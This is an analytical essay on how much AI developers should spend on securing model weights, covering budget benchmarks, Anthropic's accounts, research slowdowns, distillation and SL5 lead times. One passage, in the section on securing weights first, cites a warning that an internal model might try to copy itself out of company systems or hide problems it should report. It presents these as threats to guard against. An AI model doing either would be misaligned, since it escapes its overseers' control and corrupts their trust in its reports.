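The share of staff who work on security is probably the best of these measures for an AI developer. It leaves out the cost of chips, and some of the main threats, such as stolen passwords and bribed employees, grow with the workforce. But it misses contractors, equipment and purchased services. It also depends on who counts as security staff, since an engineer who rebuilds the interface to the weights so that nobody can copy them may well be on a research team.

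### What other organisations count

Security spending at ordinary companies is one possible benchmark. The consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 heads of cybersecurity around the world and found that their spending grew by 12% in 2025, compared with an expected 7%. More than 80% were still increasing their budgets into 2027, and most expected AI to keep pushing budgets up for another one or two years before spending returned to normal. The figures are self-reported, and BCG advises companies on such spending. The figures also cover only growth, so they can't show whether the original budgets were too small.

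Growth rates are a poor guide for a company that is expanding as fast as an AI developer. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. At RAND's staffing figure for SL3, 5% of the workforce, it would have had 47 security staff at the first date and 265 at the second. A team of 47 that grew by 12% a year, keeping pace with the companies in BCG's survey, would have reached only about 57, or 1.1% of the workforce.

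Sectors that guard against states seem like better peers, but they include different things under security:

- Banks may include the detection of payment fraud, which has no close equivalent in protecting weights.
- Defence contractors can often charge some of their security costs to government contracts, so the amount they spend may say little about what they would choose to pay for themselves.
- Government cyber budgets can mix defence with attack. The US Department of Defense's $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, which RAND cited as a sign of what attackers can afford, is an example.
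- Nuclear operators pay for armed guards and barriers that a survey of IT budgets would leave out. Much of this is meant to prevent sabotage or the theft of material, and a thief can't copy uranium over a network.

Before comparing itself with any of these, a developer would have to take out the items it doesn't need and add any that are missing. For SL5, the additions would include shielded buildings and custom hardware, which few companies in any sector buy.

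### What Anthropic's accounts imply

Anthropic's prospectus describes a leading developer's finances in unusual detail. EconoTimes gives a separate figure for computing but none for security. Potential uses of the share sale's proceeds include infrastructure, operating costs, and hiring or keeping staff, all of which could include security spending.

Anthropic's accounts can be used to convert a given percentage for security into dollars. The company had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its operating costs were about $17.0 billion, of which 53% went to computing and infrastructure. Spending 1% of operating costs on security would come to $170 million for the half-year, or $340 million over a full year at the same rate. Spending 1% of costs other than computing and infrastructure would come to $80 million for the half-year.

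Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion includes $72.4 billion of accounting charges, which arose because financial instruments it had issued to investors changed in value. These charges don't belong in this calculation, because they were not money the company spent and have no bearing on what it could devote to security. Adding them to operating costs would give a total of about $89 billion, and 1% of that would be $894 million.

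Another estimate uses RAND's 5% staffing figure, which would give Anthropic 265 security staff out of 5,300 employees. Anthropic's personnel costs for the half-year were $3.152 billion, or about $595,000 per employee, so those staff would cost about $158 million over the same period. The table shows this team's size relative to each measure.

| Measure, first half of 2026 | Amount | Share taken by a 265-person security team |
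|---|---|---|
| Employees (on 30 September) | 5,300 | 5.0% |
| Personnel costs | $3.2 billion | 5.0% |
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | 1.8% |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | 1.0% |
| Operating costs | $17.0 billion | 0.9% |

The $158 million estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic probably had fewer than 5,300 people during those six months, which would make the true average cost per person higher, and the estimate leaves out software, buildings and outside testers. But the average includes large share grants, and security staff may receive less than the researchers whom rival companies compete to hire.

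For a company of this size, the 5% figure exceeds the 100 or so security staff that RAND suggested for SL4. RAND also suggested having at least ten people with direct experience of state-level attacks, which Anthropic would find harder. Few such people exist outside governments, and a larger budget can't quickly produce more of them.

The accounts also bear on whether Anthropic could afford to spend much more on security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has about $131 billion on hand, out of $141 billion raised, and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. The commitments are less certain than the cash because, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, the October filing left the total blank after the words "more than $".

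Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. A cost of $30 billion would be 23% of Anthropic's cash but less than 4% of its computing commitments. The comparison with computing commitments is more informative if the secure facilities would replace some of the data centres the company already plans to use, because then only the extra cost of securing them would be an added expense. If the facilities were built in addition to those data centres, the comparison with cash would matter more.

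Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some freedom to spend more on security than shareholders' interests alone would justify. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. People harmed by a stolen model would presumably be among those affected. But this duty doesn't set a minimum security budget, and directors could weigh the same interests and decide to spend the money on something else.

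### Hiring spies and closing off offices

The other leading developers have mostly disclosed measures involving people and buildings, without saying how much they spend. Constantin, citing a November *Financial Times* investigation, reports that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. Intelligence agencies have skills in this that most software companies lack. In 2025 Anthropic also set up a national security advisory council, which includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

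OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and the company's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and keeps public and private meeting rooms in separate areas. At Meta, the group working on the most advanced AI has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

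These measures fit the threats the companies describe. Anthropic wrote in its filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

It is hard to tell from this evidence how much security spending has risen. Constantin gives no number of recruits from intelligence agencies, and Mahairas joined OpenAI in August 2025, well before the recent attention. Turnstiles and a few senior appointments cost very little by these companies' standards, and an advisory council may give good advice without adding anyone to the team that watches for intruders. Hiring for internal risk roles is better evidence of a change in priorities, because the controls that developers usually buy first do little against insiders.

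### Neuberger's criticism

The former US security official Anne Neuberger said in December 2026 that AI companies should be required to do more. Her criticism was partly about their spending. Faisal reports that she saw a mismatch between what they say about the risks of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity.

As Mehta notes, Neuberger formerly led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, so she knows a good deal about what states can do. Neither report of her remarks includes figures for what the companies spend or should spend. Her argument seems to be that if a company believes its models could cause catastrophic harm in the wrong hands, it should be willing to pay a lot to keep them out of those hands.

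The companies' replies don't settle the matter. Anthropic complained about how RAND assessed its security but didn't answer the point about money. It said it is investing heavily in protection against states but gave no amount. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in November, before Neuberger's remarks, that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously and considers it nationally important. According to Faisal, neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment on the newspaper's December story about their security.

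Either company could reasonably argue that it isn't limited by money, because it can't find enough people with the right experience or because suitable hardware doesn't exist yet. Brianna Rosen, the other former official quoted in the story, argued that developers would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised help from the government, which companies can't buy. A developer might also fear that publishing details of its spending would help attackers. That fear justifies secrecy about particular controls, but a thief would learn little from the total budget or the number of security staff.

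Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus complicates Neuberger's point. He thinks Anthropic played down to investors both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, what the company says about risk depends partly on its audience, and its spending is less at odds with the prospectus than with its public warnings.

### What a benchmark can show

Comparisons between developers are most useful for finding outliers. If several developers of similar size had 5% of their staff in security and another had 1%, the last company's board should ask why. The company might rely more on suppliers, count its staff differently, or have automated more of the work, or it might have neglected security while it grew. The board couldn't tell which from the comparison alone.

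Spending close to the average is much weaker evidence that a company is safe. The average company in BCG's survey reported three significant breaches and 25 incidents involving sensitive data in the previous 12 months. Most businesses can recover from that, and accepting it may even be sensible if preventing the last few breaches would cost more than the damage. If an AI developer matched the average company's spending and results, one of its three breaches might be the theft of its model weights, which it most needs to prevent because it can't undo it.

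Comparing AI developers only with one another would partly address this, since they face similar attackers, but they may all spend too little for the same reason. In the earlier hypothetical case where spending $100 million halved the chance of theft, the best extra budget was $347 million counting only the developer's losses and $995 million counting other people's losses too. For a company with Anthropic's costs, these are about 1.0% and 2.9% of yearly operating costs. If every developer followed its own interests, they would all add about 1%, and a board comparing its company with the others would not see a shortfall.

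A percentage also cannot show whether the money has bought protection against a particular tier. In the earlier example of a state attacker with five routes to the weights, spending $80 million left an 82% chance of theft because one route was still open, while spending $100 million reduced it to under 10%. Those budgets would be 0.24% and 0.29% of Anthropic's yearly operating costs, a difference that few surveys could detect.

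## What security spending displaces: research speed and other safety work

A security budget doesn't include everything a developer gives up for security. Researchers get less done when the developer restricts access to its weights, and the engineers who build the restrictions could have done other work instead, such as making AI safer. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up the opportunity cost.

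### How strong security slows research

Mehta notes that the measures Brianna Rosen recommended in December 2026, such as isolating systems and restricting staff access, could slow model development and improvement. The reports of Rosen's remarks don't include an estimate of the slowdown.

Strict code checks slow early, exploratory research the most. Suppose a researcher tries out ideas in half-hour experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. An eight-hour day allows 16 experiments. If every program must first spend half an hour passing tests and getting a signature, the researcher can run only eight. The same delay hardly matters for a three-week training run. A developer can avoid much of the slowdown by doing exploratory work on small models that need no protection.

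Restricting access also takes up staff time. Suppose a developer sides with the RAND experts who wanted very few people to have access to the weights, and cuts the number from 100 to 20. If each of the 80 people who lose access then needs two hours of help a week from someone who still has it, the remaining 20 would each spend eight hours a week helping, or a fifth of their working time. RAND noted that safer interfaces could ease this conflict considerably by letting more people use the model without being able to copy it.

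Output limits, which also divided RAND's experts, could seriously hinder interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations to explain its behaviour. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 numbers of two bytes each for every token. A full record takes two megabytes per token, so under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, researchers could export records for only 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words. They would have to analyse the records inside the protected network and export only their results.

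Even that may be difficult at SL5. *Open Questions*, a list of unresolved problems in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, includes the question of whether the proposed checks on what a chip may run are practical for interpretability research. If they aren't, strong security would slow some of the research meant to make models safer.

SL5's rule that large transfers must travel on physical media could also prevent training one model across distant sites, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly during training. Unless long-distance links prove secure enough, a developer with three equal sites could use only a third of its computing for any one training run. It could use the other two sites for different work, but its largest model would take three times as long to train.

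Protecting ideas disrupts research even more than protecting weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's five levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They expect the first two levels to cause little inconvenience, the third to impose noticeable constraints, and the top two to change how an organisation works. At level 4, staff could work remotely only from approved locations and would need a review before publishing. At level 5, staff might have to live on site, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, although researchers often need to combine ideas from several.

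Most of the experts in that study accepted that strong attackers call for strong measures and that these measures cost a lot, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the disruption. The study consulted 20 people. Its breakdown by expertise lists only one in AI research and one in AI safety, so it had little input from the people who would have to work under these measures.

### The price of a delay

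*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates how much value the owner of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in the United States would lose if it opened late. The data centre is assumed to be worth about $10 billion over its life. The last column of the table multiplies the report's results by ten as a rough estimate for a one-gigawatt site.

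| Delay | Loss at 100 megawatts | Loss at one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $1.8 billion |
| 6 months | $353 million | $3.5 billion |
| 1 year | $543 million | $5.4 billion |
| 18 months | $877 million | $8.8 billion |

At full capacity, the smaller site would bring in nearly $200 million a month, or more than $2 billion a year. A year's delay would cost the owner about a quarter of a year's revenue, because the revenue is postponed rather than lost. That is still more than the $441 million the owner would lose if electricity prices doubled.

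These figures apply most directly when security delays the opening of a data centre, for example because shielded walls take longer to build and inspect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, and the walls cause no delay if they are ready before the power supply. If they add three months, the delay costs $178 million at a 100-megawatt site. A control that lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion theft by two percentage points prevents $200 million of expected loss a year, so the delay would cancel most of its first-year benefit.

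More often, security slows down people who use a data centre that is already running. The machines still work, so the Carnegie figure doesn't apply, and the value of lost working time is a better measure of the cost. At Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of 2026, new security rules that took up 5% of everyone's time would use about $315 million of paid work a year, as much as the security team RAND suggested for SL3 would cost.

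Both estimates may be too low for a leading developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a developer that gets computing sooner can train better AI models, win more customers and use those models to help build the next ones. They don't list this compounding effect among the inputs to their estimation model. They caution that the estimation model depends on many debatable assumptions, and that 100 megawatts is no longer enough to train frontier models. They trust its general trends more than any single number.

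The estimates may overstate the loss to society as a whole. A customer who can't buy a delayed model can often buy a rival's, so part of the developer's loss is another company's gain. Some people also want slower progress. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the United States shouldn't let its AI companies push the frontier until they can keep out state hackers.

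Weak security can cause delays too. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes AI companies' faster-than-expected progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. Better security might not have prevented the request, since the government had other reasons to worry about broken encryption. But officials had already used export controls that year to take two Anthropic models off the market while the company strengthened their security. A developer that expects more such interruptions should count avoiding them as a benefit of security spending.

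### The case for securing the weights first

Developers also spend money on alignment (making models behave as people intend), evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour) and preventing misuse by customers. One argument for securing the weights first is that theft can undo some of this work. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that unsecured weights could lead to catastrophic misuse and undermine alignment efforts.

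Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that someone gets around the safeguards on a developer's service and causes a disaster, and an independent 20% chance that someone causes one with stolen weights. The total chance of a disaster is 28%. Halving the risk from the service lowers it to 24%, while halving the risk from theft lowers it to 19%. Perfect safeguards on the service would still leave a 20% chance.

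How much a theft of model weights undermines the developer's safeguards depends on who the thief is. A state would probably keep the stolen weights to itself. An amateur who wanted help with a weapon would then still have to get past the safeguards, so the money spent on safeguards wouldn't be wasted. They would lose most of their value if the thief published or sold the weights, or was the user the developer most feared.

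Harjas makes a different argument, that a developer ahead of its rivals has time to pause for tests and repairs. If a rival stole a model that could do AI research better than people can, American developers would lose the lead that gives them time to work on safety and alignment.

Security can protect a developer's lead over competitors, but it shortens that lead if it slows research. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. With a 20% chance of theft, the lead is worth 6.4 months on average. Strong security would cut the chance to 5% but delay research by two months, leaving an average lead of 5.7 months, so the developer would do better without it. If the chance of theft were 50%, the average lead without strong security would be only four months, and the security would be worth having. The break-even point is a chance of theft of about 29%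 without strong security.

Averages may be misleading, because having no lead could be much worse than having a slightly shorter one, which favours spending on security. But a lead makes AI safer only if the developer uses the extra time to be careful, and a company that always releases its next model as soon as it can has no such time to protect.

Weight security can also protect a developer from its own models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model used inside a company could become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. The output limits, access rules and monitoring that restrict a dishonest employee would also restrict such a model. These controls do much less to stop a model that does harm through its ordinary work, perhaps by writing flawed code or hiding problems it was supposed to report. To prevent that kind of harm, the developer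 needs alignment research and close supervision.

Safety research also creates some of the models that most need protection. Evaluators often use versions without the usual safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. A thief who stole one of these versions wouldn't have to remove the safeguards. Alignment researchers also train some models to deceive or misbehave so they can study them.

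The same essay therefore recommends first protecting the riskiest internal models well enough to stop an OC4 attacker. This would limit the slowdown to a small part of the company and show which controls are workable. But safety researchers would be among the first to work under the strictest rules.

### The case for spending the next dollar elsewhere

A rival can learn a great deal from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on answers collected from a stronger one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a September warning from US agencies that six Chinese AI companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main models of four American developers, on a large scale. If rivals can get much of a model's ability this way, its developer might do better to spend additional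 money on detecting suspicious customers than on protecting weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests, reportedly after training with about a tenth of the computing and budget. They attribute this partly to better techniques, including distillation. But DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts estimate its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Imitating other models may have saved DeepSeek a lot of money, but the company still needed far more resources than a thief would need to run a stolen model.

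Distillation also changes how much weight security a developer needs. In the earlier contest between a developer and a state, the state valued the weights at $4 billion. If distillation gave it three-quarters of that value, stealing the weights would add only $1 billion, and the state would be willing to spend less on a theft. Each dollar of weight security would prevent less harm, but the developer would also need to spend less to deter the state. If the developer blocked distillation, the theft would again be worth the full $4 billion. Anthropic expects this kind of shift, so a developer should plan its spending on the two threats together.

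Supporters of weight security can reply that a rival can't distil a model it can't query, such as one the developer keeps for internal research, which may be the developer's most dangerous model. Some controls, such as secure logins, would also make both theft and distillation harder. RAND noted that an attacker who took over an employee's account might reset the limits on customers' queries, which would make distillation easier.

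Rivals can steal ideas, too. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole two years' worth of methods could get about eight times as much from the same chips. A good method can also stay useful after a stolen model is outdated, because the thief can use it in every model it trains afterwards.

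Ideas are also harder to contain than weights. A daily output limit of 10 gigabytes doesn't protect a method that fits in a few lines, and an employee could give it away in casual conversation. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several leaks that didn't involve weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026 a misconfigured Anthropic system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Models can also make discoveries worth stealing. Faisal notes that an adversary that obtained AI companies' recent findings on encryption could in theory unlock huge amounts of sensitive data.

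A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen training method. A criminal group that couldn't train a frontier model might still be able to run a stolen one. Some ideas also lose their value within weeks, because better ones replace them or other developers discover them independently.

A developer can protect its ideas and weights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. This seems sensible for many developers because level 2 costs little, and strong protection disrupts fewer people when it covers weights, which can stay in a few places, than when it covers ideas. It would be a poor choice for a developer whose main advantage is a technique that a well-equipped rival could use immediately.

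Open-weight models are another reason to spend the money elsewhere. They have matched closed models on hacking tests after about eight months, so even perfect security keeps a given ability from attackers for only a limited time. A developer might do more good by helping potential victims prepare for when everyone has it.

But defenders need time for that preparation, and a theft would leave them less of it. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview before Mozilla used it to fix Firefox could have looked for the same flaws while they were still exploitable. Security and early access for defenders each make the other more valuable, because security keeps the model from attackers for longer and early access lets defenders use those extra months. A developer should therefore be wary of cutting one to fund the other.

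Some experts think the strongest states will break in whatever a developer does. If they are right, the case for putting alignment research ahead of SL5 is stronger, although SL5 might still delay a theft or help detect it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. A developer that expects to have very dangerous models in two years can't rely on SL5 alone, and however good its security, it needs to know how those models will behave.

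Secrecy can keep out researchers who might find problems the developer has missed. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. *Washington refuse qu'Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) attributed this to the US government, which wanted access first.

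These cases are weak evidence against weight security. An outside tester can study a model's behaviour through a supervised interface without a copy of the weights, and the reported obstacle was a government decision. The restrictions also didn't last for OpenAI's models, since the institute published tests of two new ones on 1 December.

Securing a model's weights conflicts more directly with outside research that needs access to the model's internals. A developer could invite vetted researchers to work inside its protected network, but they would face the same output limits and code checks as its own staff and might have to let the company review their papers before publication. Researchers who refused these terms could study open-weight models instead, though they might miss problems that arise only in more capable models.

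### Which resources really compete

The leading developers have plenty of money. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and suggests that companies like it should invest more in security research. A valuation is not cash, but Anthropic alone has about $131 billion on hand. The essay also notes that developers have spent most of the capital they have raised on computing, so extra money for security could come from there rather than from alignment research. Security and alignment research compete directly for money only if managers pay for both from a fixed safety budget, though they could choose to enlarge it.

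A specialist in catching spies probably couldn't do alignment research, so hiring one takes little away from it. But a developer may need the same senior engineers to rebuild the interface to the weights, detect misuse and run evaluations, because all three require detailed knowledge of its systems. These engineers are much harder to replace. The table gives a hypothetical example, in which an engineer-month is one engineer's work for a month.

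| Project | Engineer-months | Other costs | Fall in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interface to the weights | 120 | $10 million | $300 million |
| Improve the detection of misuse | 60 | $40 million | $200 million |
| Automate tests for dangerous abilities | 60 | $40 million | $180 million |

If the developer has plenty of engineers but only $50 million, it should rebuild the interface and improve misuse detection, which together prevent $500 million of expected loss. If it has plenty of money but only 120 engineer-months, it should do the other two projects before the interface. Together they take as much engineering time as the interface rebuild but prevent $380 million of expected loss instead of $300 million. A developer that ranks projects only by return per dollar would put the interface first in both cases.

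Security can also tie up computing power. Guards and login keys use almost none, but other teams can't easily use the spare capacity of an isolated cluster. If a 100-megawatt cluster stood idle a tenth of the time as a result, the lost capacity would be worth nearly $20 million a month at the Carnegie report's prices. Alignment and evaluation teams that rely on spare capacity could be the first to lose computing power, unless the developer reserved some for them.

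Managers' attention may be the scarcest resource. Someone senior has to decide who loses access, settle complaints and persuade researchers to accept slower work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that proposals that ignore these burdens lead to further inertia. It recommends regularly surveying staff about what they need and using their answers to design the controls.

RAND's list for SL4 includes putting leak prevention ahead of the organisation's other goals. A fixed rule like this could save managers from repeating the same argument, but an evaluation team that asked for faster access to a dangerous model would usually lose to the security team, even when delaying the test was the greater risk.

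## Lead times and the order of upgrades

Every control has a lead time, the time between deciding on it and having it work. A developer can change its login rules within weeks, but it can't get a new shielded building this year at any price. A developer that always buys whatever gives the most protection per dollar today will keep putting off the slowest controls, and may then need one years before it can be ready.

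### Weeks, months and years

| Lead time | Controls | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Login rules, removal of spare copies, shorter access lists, two-person approval for copying weights | Changing settings and staff habits |
| Months | Narrow interfaces to the weights, monitoring, insider programmes | Engineering, hiring, learning what normal activity looks like |
| Years | Shielded buildings, security features in AI chips, vetted staff, trustworthy supply chains | Construction, manufacturers' design schedules, investigations, new suppliers |

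Thiergart and colleagues say that developers must plan the slowest controls years in advance, but they don't say how long each control takes, so this sorting is a rough judgement. Some controls could belong in two rows. For example, deleting a known spare copy of the weights takes minutes, but finding the forgotten copies and moving researchers' work off them may take months.

Anthropic has published some dates for work in the middle group. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal of building an automated system to find ways around the company's screening for chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for such gaps. Anthropic finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months and almost three months ahead of its target. That project guards against misuse rather than theft, but the engineering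 is similar. Improving security across a whole company takes longer. In the May 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic gave itself until July 2027 to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that ordinary US data centres take 24 months from approval to first operation, which is a reasonable minimum for a more secure building. Shielding is hard to add later, and Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include it from the start as far as practicable. The developer therefore has to choose a security level before construction begins.

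Chip manufacturers must include security features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory, so a developer can ask for a feature too late. Suppose a manufacturer starts a new design every two years and takes three years from first plans to delivery. A developer that asks just before a design starts waits three years. If it asks a month after the start, it waits 23 months for the next design to begin and then another three years, or almost five years. Asking takes little effort, so a developer should do it early even if it may never need the feature.

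In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) judged US government clearance too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff aren't US citizens. Private vetting may be faster, but Thiergart and colleagues call for repeating it every 18 months at the lowest sensitivity level and every 13 months at the highest. On the 13-month schedule, a developer that vetted its weight custodians at the start of a 30-month building project would have to check them twice more before the building opened.

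Thiergart also said that the industry had no time to move its hardware supply chain to the United States and would need other controls to compensate. A developer can do the same for any control that would take too long to put in place. For example, if it can't get trustworthy chips by 2029, an output limit could partly compensate for the lack of them.

### Finishing one level before starting the next

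RAND generally advised developers to make one level's controls mature and effective before paying for the next level's. The higher level's controls add little while an attacker with a smaller budget can still get in through a gap at a lower level.

RAND made an exception for developers that have to move up several security levels within a few years. They may need to identify the higher-level measures that would take too long if left until later, and start them alongside the lower-level work.

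Suppose that in January 2027 a developer needs a year to complete SL3, another year for SL4, and 30 months for an SL5 building. If it does these in order, the building opens in July 2031. If it starts the building immediately, while it works on SL3 and then SL4, the building opens in July 2029, two years sooner, and both lower levels are complete by then.

The developer can find out which controls it can't postpone by subtracting each one's lead time from the date when it might need that control. If it might need SL5 in January 2029, it can finish SL3 first and start a nine-month interface project as late as April 2028. It has to start the building earlier because the building's lead time is longer.

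Projects running in parallel interfere least with each other when they use different people. Work by architects and chip manufacturers takes little time from the engineers finishing SL3, but research on how to run an AI company on an isolated network may take a lot.

Anthropic had to make this choice in 2026. It had begun two "moonshot" research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, one of them a mock secure research environment. In May it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into its company-wide list of improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. For a company at or just below SL3, this follows RAND's general rule, and a delay of four and a half months is short for a programme that will take years. But RAND meant its exception for slow work of this kind, because a developer will nearly always have something more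 urgent to do, and a series of short, sensible postponements could add up to years.

### The SL5 Task Force's timetable

The SL5 Task Force applies RAND's exception to a whole security level, so its draft covers only the slow controls. It wants developers to have an upgrade option, meaning preparation that gives no protection yet but lets them switch on SL5 within about six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to work at SL5 now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the time needed to switch as three to six months.

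How quickly a developer can reach SL5 depends on the slowest part it hasn't prepared. If the building and chips are ready but vetting enough staff takes 15 months, the developer is 15 months from SL5. The many ordinary controls that the draft leaves out can also delay SL5, so a developer has to keep working through SL3 and SL4 while it prepares.

The Task Force's target date has slipped. In May 2025 Thiergart spoke of creating the option within three years, or by May 2028, and said the effort was probably already about three years late. By March 2026 the target was 2028 or 2029.

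Even if the Task Force meets this target, some developers may need SL5 earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks AI systems will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5 on the default path. In the May roadmap, Anthropic considered it plausible that its systems would automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues cite an OpenAI forecast of automated researchers by 2028. The SL5 option will arrive roughly one to three years late if Anthropic's early date is right, but could be just in time if OpenAI's is.

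### Working backwards from the model

Suppose a model that needs SL5 could arrive in January 2029, and a secure data centre takes 30 months to build, six more than an ordinary one. The developer would have to start building by July 2026 to be ready in time. If it starts in January 2027, the data centre will open in July 2029, and for six months the developer will have to either hold the model back or run it with weaker protection.

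The cost of running it with weaker protection depends on how much SL5 would have helped. Suppose SL5 costs $500 million a year to run, including lost research time, and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion theft from 20% to 5%, which prevents $1.5 billion of expected loss a year. Each year of delay then costs a net $1 billion. Opening too early also costs money, because the building stands idle. If the building costs $1 billion, loses 10% of its value each year, and ties up money that could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, each idle year costs $200 million. The table shows the cost for different arrival dates if the developer starts in January 2027.

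| Model arrives | Building opens (July 2029) | Cost of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 18 months late | $1.5 billion |
| January 2029 | 6 months late | $500 million |
| July 2029 | On time | $0 |
| January 2030 | 6 months early | $100 million |
| January 2031 | 18 months early | $300 million |

Lateness costs five times as much as earliness, so the developer shouldn't simply aim for the date when it thinks the model is most likely to arrive. Let F be the chance that the model has arrived by the time the building opens. Opening a month later costs about $83 million if the model is already there and saves about $17 million if it isn't. The best opening date is the one at which these balance:

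F × 83 = (1 − F) × 17

This gives an F of about 17%, or one in six. If the model is equally likely to arrive at any time from January 2028 to January 2031, a sixth of that period will have passed by July 2028. The developer should have started 30 months before that, in January 2026. Aiming instead for the midpoint, July 2029, would have raised its expected cost from bad timing from $250 million to $450 million. Since the best starting date has already passed, starting immediately is now the least expensive option.

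Counting harm to other people makes the best date earlier still. If a theft would also do $50 billion of damage to others, each year the building is late costs $8.5 billion. The building should then open when there is only about a 2% chance that the model has arrived, which in this example is late January 2028.

Holding the model back until the building opens would avoid these losses, but the developer would give up the model's earnings in the meantime. If those are more than $1 billion a year, a developer that considers only its own interests will run the model without SL5. For society, waiting would still be better unless the model was worth more than $8.5 billion a year.

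### What an upgrade option is worth

So far these sums assume that a model needing SL5 will certainly arrive. If it might not, the developer should prepare only if:

chance of needing the upgrade × net benefit of having it on time > cost of preparing

A developer can also prepare to different degrees. In the next table, each year of SL5 protection is still worth $1 billion after running costs, and the developer does not decide to upgrade until the model arrives. The last column shows the result of applying the rule to each step separately, comparing the step's extra cost with its extra benefit.

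| Preparation | Spent in advance | Wait after deciding | Net benefit if needed | Take this step if the chance of need exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30 months | – | – |
| Designs, site and permits | $100 million | 18 months | $1 billion | 10% |
| Nearly finished building and vetted core staff | $600 million | 6 months | $2 billion | 50% |
| Finished building, fully staffed | $1 billion | None | $2.5 billion | 80% |

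A developer that sees a 30% chance of needing SL5 should pay for the designs, the site and the permits, but not yet for construction. This costs much less than a full commitment and shortens the wait by 12 months.

The rule is a little too strict, because a developer that does need SL5 would have had to pay most of these costs anyway. If preparation wastes money only when the model never arrives, the threshold for the second step falls from 50% to 33%. That threshold is still high for the six-month wait that the Task Force wants, which requires most of the building to exist in advance. If the developer also counts the $50 billion of outside damage, the threshold falls to about 6%. A company may therefore reasonably decline to pay for a six-month option that a government would want it to have.

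### Obsolete designs, poor forecasts and excuses for delay

A developer may build the wrong thing. Data centres change quickly, and the next generation of chips may need more power or different racks. The threat may change too. Thiergart and colleagues say that the right building rules depend on whether the developer fears only theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and theft of ideas. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart expected sabotage to matter more if China caught up, because China would then have less to gain from stealing a model. A developer that had built only against theft might have to rebuild.

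Nevo's proposal partly addresses this problem by starting with a feasibility study, then building small pilot sites, and only then full-scale facilities. In an emergency, a pilot site could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need SL5. But if the study takes six months, the pilot 18 and the full facility 30, the whole sequence takes four and a half years. A developer could shorten it by buying land and power for the full site while testing the pilot, since it would need them under almost any design.

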